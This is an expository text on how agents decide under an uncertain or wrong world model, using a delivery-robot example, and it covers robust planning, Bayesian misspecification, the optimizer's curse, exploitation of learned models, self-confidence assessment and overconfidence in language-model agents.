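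Another cautious approach is to judge a policy by its largest possible regret instead of its worst outcome. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) belongs to a line of work that takes this approach. A robot that takes the bridge earns 20 less than it could have if the true probability is 0.6, while one that goes round earns 40 less if it is 0.9. A robot that minimizes its largest regret therefore takes the bridge.

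Expected utility already accounts for catastrophes, which are sometimes used to defend worst-case planning. If a closed bridge meant losing the robot in the river, the −100 should be a much larger loss, and the ordinary rule would then choose the long route at 0.75. Robust planning protects against a wrong probability, and it is worth the loss in expected utility mainly when the estimate is poor and a mistake would be serious.

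### When no hypothesis is true

Both approaches assume that the truth lies somewhere in the prior or the range. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with, so a hypothesis it never considered stays at probability zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that when the truth is not among those hypotheses, the agent's probability concentrates, under certain conditions, around the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average difference between the log-probability that the truth assigns to the data and the log-probability that the hypothesis assigns to it.

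The hypothesis that predicts best can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses, "mostly open" (0.8) and "mostly closed" (0.2), when the bridge is actually open on 60% of days. With enough data it becomes nearly certain of 0.8, the closer of the two. It then expects 60 from every trip over the bridge but gets 20 on average. If it had believed the other hypothesis, which is further from the truth, it would have taken the long way round and got 40.

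The agent's beliefs may never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. Suppose the bridge is open on exactly half of all days, so that the robot's two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each open day multiplies the odds in favor of "mostly open" by 4, and each closed day divides them by 4. After 100 days, a surplus of ten open or ten closed days would be ordinary, and it would give odds of about a million to one in favor of a false hypothesis. Eventually the surplus reverses, and the robot becomes just as sure of the other false hypothesis.

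Similar trouble can arise in models more flexible than a pair of rigid hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found it in linear regression, one of the most common statistical models. Half their data points followed a simple linear relation with random noise, and the other half were exactly at zero with no noise. The model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere, but it contained a simple version with the right line. Standard Bayesian inference still shifted towards more complex versions as data accumulated, and it predicted poorly.

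The posterior was also overconfident. Grünwald and van Ommen measured this by dividing the actual squared error by the error expected under the posterior, so a ratio above 1 indicates overconfidence. Adding more complex candidates slowed recovery when the model was wrong and did almost no harm when it was right. This happens because a mixture of many bad models can assign the data higher probability than any single model does. Bayes' rule then favors the mixture, even though the mixture's central prediction is worse.

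Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, so that each data point moves the belief less. The algorithm picks η by checking how well the resulting beliefs would have predicted each successive point. SafeBayes did nearly as well as the standard method when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a nasty example, and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way. With η = 0.1, the robot's million-to-one odds would shrink to a more sensible 4 to 1, but both hypotheses would still be false.

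Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, change the hypotheses instead. They argue that an agent in the physical world cannot have the exact truth among its hypotheses, because any complete description of the world would be far too large for it to use. So each of their hypotheses makes a weaker claim, assigning to every action a convex set of probability distributions (one that includes all mixtures of its members). Nature may pick a different member each round, even in response to what the agent has done. For example, a hypothesis might say that the bridge is open with a probability of at least 0.6. This hypothesis stays true if the probability varies from day to day for reasons the robot can't model, as long as it never drops below 0.6.

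Under such a hypothesis, an agent that acts well is guaranteed a certain reward, and regret is how far a learner's reward falls short of that guarantee. Under "at least 0.6", the guarantee is 40 per trip, from taking the long route. If "at least 0.75" is also among the hypotheses and is true, the guarantee is 50, and a learner with low regret will average about 50 or more in the long run without being told which hypothesis holds. For tasks that repeat over *T* episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on total regret that grows with the square root of *T*, where the earlier bound grew with *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. A hundred times as many episodes therefore cuts the bound on average regret by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 under the earlier bound.

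Most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs assumed that the agent trains in an accurate simulation and the real world differs from it by a limited amount. This framework lets the agent learn directly from the real world. But at least one hypothesis must still be true, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient, so for now it is more a theoretical result than a practical method.

### Why maximizing makes errors worse

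An agent that chooses the option with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that option, even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose a robot is choosing among ten routes, each truly worth 40, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard error of 10. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best-looking route appears to be worth about 55. The robot picks that route and gets about 15 less than it expected.

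Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than they first reported, however. For true values one standard error apart, their *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

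Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and that the decision itself may still be fine. In the example, every route is equally good, so the robot loses nothing by its choice. The decision suffers when some estimates are noisier than others, because maximizing favors the options that the agent knows least about. Suppose the ten routes are really worth 30 each and the robot can also take the familiar long route, which it knows to be worth 40. At least one of the ten will look better than 40 about 82% of the time, and the robot then loses 10 by taking it.

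Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. If the true values of routes vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation, the robot should halve each estimate's distance from 40, so a route estimated at 55 counts as 47.5. Ranking options by these corrected values removes the curse if the prior is right. The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer’s Curse* (2025) object that the necessary probabilities may not be available, and instead propose looking for an option that stays good enough under large errors. The objection is fair, because errors in the prior can mislead the agent just as errors in the estimates did.

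### Planners that exploit flaws in learned models

A planner may compare thousands of action sequences, and if its world model is a learned neural network, every comparison contains some error. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when such a planner searches for longer. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores predicted by the model, samples new ones near those, and repeats. After 11 rounds, its plans succeeded in the simulator on 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds the figure was 39%, and after 60 it was 28%, while the plans' predicted scores kept improving. Some of the final plans left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

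Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems. The model's predictions barely distinguished bad plans from good ones, because the search had selected every plan for its predicted success. Limiting actions to the range seen in training helped on the wall task but lowered success on the other two tasks where they tried it.

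A consistency check worked better. A small second network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. On the wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. Part of the problem on that task came from the training data, where position labels didn't match the images. Training the model further on corrected labels gave 82%.

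Learned rewards are vulnerable in the same way. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that score plans with a reward learned from preference labels, and searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. One scorer predicted 88% of held-out labels correctly, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. Accuracy on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can rank the unusual plans that a search finds.

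*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. A robot that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.65 has such a model, because it prefers the bridge. The paper proves that if policies may change over time, any model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must reverse it for some pair of policies, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a reversal or that the resulting loss will be large, and the paper derives a planning horizon within which large reversals cannot occur.

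Short horizons help because errors build up along a plan. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the error in predicted return that can grow with the square of the plan's length, so doubling the length may quadruple the error. Leaving a behavior out of the model can do more damage. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) studied world models written as code. When the code left out one way the environment could behave, the planner got stuck at the same boundary in every episode and lost nearly all the available return. A model whose predictions look right can still get the return wrong. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three families of models that generate video frames for 26 Atari games, and found that errors in predicted return cluster at the moments when the player scores or the game ends.

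Some planners show little sign of exploiting errors in their model. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2, but stronger optimization did not clearly make this worse. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one task, and suggests that short plans and replanning at every step may be the reason. Replanning alone isn't always enough, since the consistency check of Tian and colleagues raised success on a block-moving task from 70% to 81% even when the planner replanned. Model exploitation is therefore a common risk but not a certainty, so a designer has to measure it for each combination of model and planner.

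### What a competent agent must have learned

One might hope to avoid all this by training an agent to act well without any explicit world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with sufficiently general abilities will have learned one anyway. They consider agents that can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* steps, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any such agent, they show how to recover the probability P of each transition in its environment from its choices alone, with an error of at most

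√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals and record which one it pursues. Since the agent is competent, its choice indicates which goal is more achievable, much as a choice between coffee and a gamble on tea or milk reveals a utility. With δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.8 can be off by up to 0.2 if *n* is 10 and by up to 0.06 if *n* is 100. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent always failed completely at some goals.

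This result is stronger than Savage's theorem, which attributes beliefs to an agent whether or not they are accurate. But it still allows errors about rare events, which are the errors that matter most to a planner. For an event that happens one time in a hundred, the error bound at *n* = 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability, so a highly competent agent may know nothing about rare closures. The result also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

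### Signs of a wrong model

An agent can check its world model by comparing its predictions with what happens, since it can't compare the model itself with the truth. A useful measure of the agent's surprise at an observation, in bits, is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to that observation.

| Sign | Check | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Too much surprise | Compare average surprise with the average that the model predicts | At a belief of 0.8 it expects 0.72 bits a day, but gets 1.32 if the bridge is open half the time |
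| Returns below prediction | Compare average return with expected utility, allowing for chance | It expects 60 per trip with a standard error of 8 over 100 trips, so an average of 30 is not bad luck |
| Patterned errors | Look for runs, or for times and places where predictions fail | The bridge is closed for a week at a time, while the model treats days as independent |
| Beliefs that don't settle | Track the odds between hypotheses as data accumulate | It is nearly certain of "mostly open" in spring and of "mostly closed" in autumn |
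| Harder search, worse results | Carry out the plans from short and long searches and compare them | It examines more routes and delivers fewer parcels |

None of these is conclusive. Some shortfall in returns is normal for any agent that picks the best-looking of many options. A slipping wheel or a dirty lens would also lower returns, which is why some systems treat high surprise as a cue to reassess their own abilities. A vague model can also be wrong without failing the surprise test. A robot that gives "open" a probability of 0.5 expects exactly 1 bit of surprise each day, and gets 1 bit whether the bridge is always open or always closed.

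How to fix the model depends on which sign of error appears. If surprise is too high but the errors have no pattern, the model may just need more accurate probabilities, which more data will supply. Bridge closures that last a week suggest that the model lacks a state, such as "under repair", which a designer or someone who knows the bridge has to supply.

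## Estimating what the agent itself can do

A robot that knows exactly how often the bridge is open can still choose the wrong route if it misjudges its own ability to climb the ramp. As before, the short route is worth 160*c* − 100, where *c* is now the probability that the robot gets up the ramp. The long route is worth 40, so the short route is better only if *c* is above 0.875. If *c* is 0.8, the short route is worth 28.

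Suppose the robot believes *c* is 0.95 when it is really 0.8. It expects 52 from the short route, takes it, and gets 28 on average, which is 12 less than the long route would have earned. If it believes *c* is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, it overrates itself but still chooses the right route, so the error does no harm. Underrating can do as much harm as overrating. A robot that believes *c* is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 takes the long route and earns 12 less per trip than the short route would have averaged. It is also less likely to discover its mistake, because it never tries the ramp.

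A single average may not be enough, because capability varies with conditions. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, and the robot gets up a dry ramp 95% of the time and a wet one 35% of the time, which makes 80% overall. Rain has no effect on the bridge. Three robots with the same climbing ability but different estimates would then do as follows:

| Estimate of *c* | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score | Average utility |
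|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 every day | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 40 |
| 0.95 when dry, 0.35 when wet | 0 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 49 |
| 0.99 when dry, 0.90 when wet | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 28 |

Overconfidence here is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count half, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The first robot has perfect calibration, but it can't tell good days from bad ones and always goes round. The third robot discriminates as well as the second but takes the bridge in the rain.

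### Simulating the agent's own policy

An agent with a world model can estimate its chances by running its own policy in the model many times and looking at the distribution of outcomes. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call this outcome assessment. The user first sets a minimum acceptable outcome, *z*\*. Let G be the average amount by which outcomes exceed *z*\*, counting the others as zero, and let L be the average amount by which they fall short of it, calculated in the same way. The agent's confidence is then

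(G − L) / (G + L),

which runs from −1, when every outcome falls short, to 1, when none does.

If the delivery robot simulates the short route 1,000 times with *c* at 0.8, about 640 trips end in a delivery worth 100 and 360 in a failure worth −100. With the long route's 40 as the standard, G is 0.64 × 60 = 38.4 and L is 0.36 × 140 = 50.4, so the robot's confidence is −0.14. Raising *c* to 0.95 raises the confidence to 0.15. G − L always equals the expected utility minus the standard, so here choosing by the sign of the confidence leads to the same route as the expected-utility rule.

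Israelsen and colleagues argue against reporting only expected utility because it hides the spread of outcomes, including the worst ones, and because its scale is arbitrary. A dispatcher told that the expected utility is 28 learns little from the number. The confidence score, by contrast, stays the same if the designer multiplies every utility by ten. But it also reduces the distribution to one number, so a moderately positive score could come from likely small gains with a slight risk of a large loss, or from likely small losses with a small chance of a very large gain.

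Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) extends the method to outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural numeric value. A designer might rank deliveries as "failed", "late" and "on time" and number the classes 0, 1 and 2. If "late" is the minimum acceptable outcome, a late delivery adds 1 to the favorable side, an on-time delivery adds 2, and a failure adds 1 to the unfavorable side, each weighted by its simulated probability. The designer can therefore assess something the reward function leaves out, such as damage to the parcel.

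A well-designed agent can get a low score because its task is hard. In the main example of Israelsen and colleagues, a doughnut truck has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. They simulated an optimal driving policy 10,000 times on one road network. The gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of the runs, so the score was negative even though no better policy existed.

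### Reassessing after a surprise

An estimate made at the depot can go out of date on the road. Rerunning the simulations at every step would keep it current but could take too much computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes event-triggered GOA (ET-GOA), which reassesses only when an observation doesn't match the model's predictions.

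ET-GOA measures disagreement with a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the one the agent made. A low value means high surprise. Suppose the robot's model gives a probability of 0.7 to no wheel slips at the foot of the ramp, 0.2 to one slip, 0.07 to two and 0.03 to three or more. The index is then 0.10 for one slip and 0.03 for two. With the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used, two slips would make the robot stop relying on its first estimate and simulate the rest of the trip from its current position.

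Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that could deliver cargo to any of three goals. Craters damaged the vehicle, and dust made its movements erratic. It chose the goal with the highest confidence and made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, GOA and ET-GOA did equally well, and both beat a random choice of goal. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the vehicle's knowledge, ET-GOA made significantly more deliveries than GOA or a random choice. ET-GOA's trigger was the number of craters and dust zones within sensor range, so the vehicle could change its goal before it hit anything.

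### The five factors of machine self-confidence

Simulated outcomes are one part of a larger scheme that Israelsen and colleagues call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). It has a separate indicator for each part of the decision process that might fail.

| Factor | What it measures | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | How well the agent's version of the task matches what the user wants | Whether 100, −100 and 40 reflect the user's priorities |
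| Model and data validity | How well the model's predictions match observations | Whether the wheels slip as often as the model predicts |
| Solver quality | How well the planning method does compared with a trusted one | Whether a quick search finds as good a route as a thorough one |
| Expected outcome assessment | Whether the policy's likely outcomes meet the user's standard | Whether trips over the bridge are worth at least 40 |
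| Past experience | What earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks show | How often this robot, or another like it, has climbed the ramp |

Israelsen and colleagues work out calculations for only two of these, outcome assessment and solver quality. To measure solver quality, they compare the distribution of rewards from the agent's planner with the distribution from a slower, trusted planner. Running the trusted planner on every new task would remove the benefit of using a faster one, so they trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict its performance. A score of 1 means the two planners are equally good, and 0 means the agent's planner is much worse.

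Their results show why an agent should not carry its confidence from one task to another. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted standard was a planner that looked nine steps ahead, and planners that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well. On a network of 45 junctions, planners with a similar look-ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead. A planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, and looking a little further did not always help. This may be because planners that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead detected enough danger to hesitate but did not look far enough to find a way past it.

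The factors also depend on one another. On an easy road network, Israelsen and colleagues gave the truck a policy from a solver that had not finished its calculations, and outcome assessment fell to −1. The score was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw only this number might have blamed the roads. Outcome assessment depends on a sound solver, and both depend on a valid model. A simple way to combine the factors is to report the lowest score.

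Even partial reports can be useful. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), 255 people decided whether to dispatch the doughnut truck in 40 cases. Those who saw one or both of the two computed factors scored markedly higher than those who saw neither. The reports raised their trust in the truck only a little and barely changed how long they took to decide.

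### When the simulation shares the planner's error

Simulation can't reveal an error that is built into the simulator. Suppose the robot's world model assumes new tires, which would get it up the ramp 95% of the time, but its tires are worn and the true figure is 80%. Ten thousand simulated climbs would put the success rate at about 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.002. More simulations would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate about 0.15 too high. Since the planner relies on the same model, the self-assessment repeats the planner's mistake instead of revealing it.

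ET-GOA may detect such an error without correcting it. When the wheels slip more than expected, the robot reruns its simulations in the same model. If that model has no state for worn tires, the new estimate will be about as wrong as the old one. Conlon and colleagues did not test this case. Their agent's model had the same dynamics as the environment and lacked only the new obstacles, so they showed that ET-GOA copes with an outdated map.

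Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's self-assessment relies largely on its own version of the task and "may be untrustworthy to start with". They suggest using the Brier score to compare predicted success with actual results. The score measures only how accurate the predictions are, so a robot that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect score.

A few real attempts can therefore be more useful than thousands of simulated ones. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 25 real climbs. If its true success rate were 0.95, five or more failures would happen less than 1% of the time. With a uniform prior, these results give an estimate of 21/27, or 0.78, which is low enough that the robot should go round. Feedback from people who know the robot can also improve the estimate.

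### Overconfidence in language-model agents

A large language model that acts as an agent, for example by fixing bugs in software, usually has no explicit simulator of its own behavior. Researchers instead ask it for the probability that it will succeed, then compare its estimates with its results.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three such experiments. In the first, they gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one. They turned off the hidden reasoning some models do before answering, because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chances. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at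 this. Only the Claude models showed a trend toward less overconfidence and better recognition of which tasks they would solve.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, and ran 512 nine-contract sequences. On average, accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

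The models could see their earlier contracts and results, and were told that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. But it did not get better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, and its stated estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success on more than half of the tasks.

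Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models' decisions at least followed from their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found a cut-off that matched nearly all of a model's decisions, with the model accepting contracts when its estimate was above the cut-off and declining them when it was below. They used these cut-offs to derive a utility function for each model. Every function rose with profit and showed risk aversion, so Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models were approximately rational given their estimates.

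The rising utility functions are weak evidence for this, because the method yields a rising function from any set of cut-offs strictly between 0 and 1. The consistency of the decisions is better evidence, although Barkan and colleagues chose each cut-off to fit those decisions as well as possible. On this reading, the models were like the delivery robot that believes 0.95, with a reasonable decision rule but a bad estimate. Risk aversion also hid some of their overconfidence. An agent that only wants to maximize profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, but a model that requires an 80% chance will turn down some of the contracts that it overrates.

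Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found the same bias in *Blind Spots*, which studied tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Before each task, a model saw only the description and gave five estimates of its chance of success. The researchers compared the average of these estimates with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. They tested one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on a set of 100 tasks (TBLite) and a harder set of 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.1).

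| Model | Actual success, TBLite | Gap, TBLite | Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The gap is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B therefore expected to succeed about 80% of the time and Tmax-9B about 77%, although Tmax-9B was clearly better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This one case suggests that their estimates reflected how the task looked more than what each model could do. Even the smallest gap in the table, 13 points, would mislead the delivery robot, because it would raise a true capability of 0.8 to an estimated 0.93, above the break-even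 point of 0.875.

### Before, during and after the task

An agent's estimates should improve as it works, because it learns how hard the task is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the task, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy saw only the task and the existing code at first, then the work in progress at three points, and finally the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

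| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap after the task, predicting a success rate of 77% when the actual rate was 22%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 was ever underconfident, when the work was three-quarters done. All three models became less confident as they worked, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro the drop had no significant relation to the result. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed, whereas a useful warning sign would fall more on failures. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned tasks it was going to complete about as readily as those it was going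 to fail.

Seeing the finished patch did not help either. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the task than after it, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 falling to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, though with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and correctly warned that the agent might not know the name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

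Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern in their third experiment, in which ten models worked through 499 software tasks and gave an estimate after every command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Barkan and colleagues also took estimates from the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues took them from a separate copy, which may be more critical of the work. Together, the two studies give no reason to assume that later estimates are better.

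Both studies count a task as a success only if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. Faulty tests that reject correct patches would make a model look more overconfident than it is, but such errors would have to be very common to explain a gap of 55 points.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to change the question. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. Average estimates fell to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.5, but were still 20 to 40 points above the actual success rates. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line patch that failed. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the patch 25%. Bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary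 ones.

Lowering estimates equally for good and bad patches helps only with calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that the reviewer found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

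When estimates are uniformly biased, simple arithmetic can correct them better than the bug-finding prompt. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed rates, after grouping similar estimates) from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30. But a model with almost no discrimination can also achieve a low calibration error by giving its average success rate every time, like the robot that says 0.80 whatever the weather. The correction also needs a record of results on similar tasks. On the harder benchmark, the success rates of the models studied by Suvarna and colleagues fell by more than their estimates did, so a correction fitted to easy tasks would have been too small for hard ones.

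Combining an agent's estimates from before and after a task helps somewhat. Taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. Agreement between models is a poor safeguard. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before starting on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

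For the delivery robot, the most useful of these remedies is a record of its own climbs, sorted by conditions that affect the ramp. If it has succeeded on 80% of the climbs it rated at 95%, it should plan with 0.8 for those climbs. A designer could also leave the estimate to an outside evaluator, but evaluators find it hard too. In June 2026 the evaluation organization METR gave a range for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task it completes half the time), but did not consider the figures robust.

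## Judging how far to trust sensors, tools and advisers

An agent can believe or doubt an outside evaluator's estimate, just as it can a camera image, a search result or a dispatcher's advice. The agent may have to work out for itself how reliable each source is.

### What a report proves

A sensor model gives the probability of each report in each state. Suppose the delivery robot's camera is right 90% of the time, so that it shows "open" with probability 0.9 when the bridge is open and 0.1 when it is closed. The robot starts with a belief of 0.8 that the bridge is open. If the camera shows "closed", Bayes' rule gives

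P(open | "closed") = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308.

The calculation is easier in odds. A belief of 0.8 that the bridge is open means odds of 4 to 1. The robot multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the bridge is open divided by its probability if the bridge is closed. For an "open" report from this camera, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds rise to 36 to 1. A "closed" report would divide the original odds by 9.

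| Camera | Likelihood ratio of "open" | Belief after "open" | Belief after "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 9 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 0.857 | 0.727 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With the 60% camera, the robot's belief that the bridge is open stays above the break-even point of 0.7 even after a "closed" report, so the robot takes the bridge whatever the camera shows.

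The robot needs the probability of each report in each state, because a single accuracy figure can be misleading. A camera stuck on "open" is right on 80% of days, but its reports give no information about the bridge. Another camera might always report "open" when the bridge is open, but also on half the days when it is closed. It is right on 90% of days, like the camera in the first row, but its "closed" report proves that the bridge is closed, while its "open" report raises the belief that the bridge is open only to 0.889.

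### When sources share their errors

Two "closed" reports from cameras that are each right 90% of the time divide the odds that the bridge is open by 81, which lowers the belief that it is open to 0.047. This assumes that the cameras' errors are independent, so that once we know the state of the bridge, one camera's report tells us nothing more about the other's. If the second report copies the first, it would be "closed" whether or not the bridge was open, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 0.308, its value after the first report. If the second source copies half the time and makes its own observation otherwise, the belief should be 0.205.

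A robot that mistakes the copy for a second observation goes round, which is still the right choice. The mistake changes its decision if a third, independent camera of the same quality then shows "open". The robot's belief that the bridge is open should return to 0.8, and it should take the bridge. Because it counted the copy, its belief rises only to 0.308 and it still goes round.

An agent can also become overconfident by treating repeated readings as independent evidence. Suppose a smear on the lens of the 60% camera makes it show "closed" in ten successive frames. A robot that treats the frames as independent lowers its probability that the bridge is open to 0.065. But the ten frames contain no more evidence than one, which would leave the probability at 0.727. The designer can prevent this error by making the smear part of the hidden state, so that the planner's model predicts matching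 frames whether or not the bridge is closed.

The same problem affects agents that consult several language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

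*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, where independence would predict one in ten thousand.

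By the same measure, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found ten judges to be worth 3.51, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 30 numerical estimates from different models to be worth 1.65. Models also often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

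*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that hard questions could explain some of this even if the models share no flaw. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping questions by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. The cause matters little to an agent counting votes, because agreement is weaker evidence than it seems in either case.

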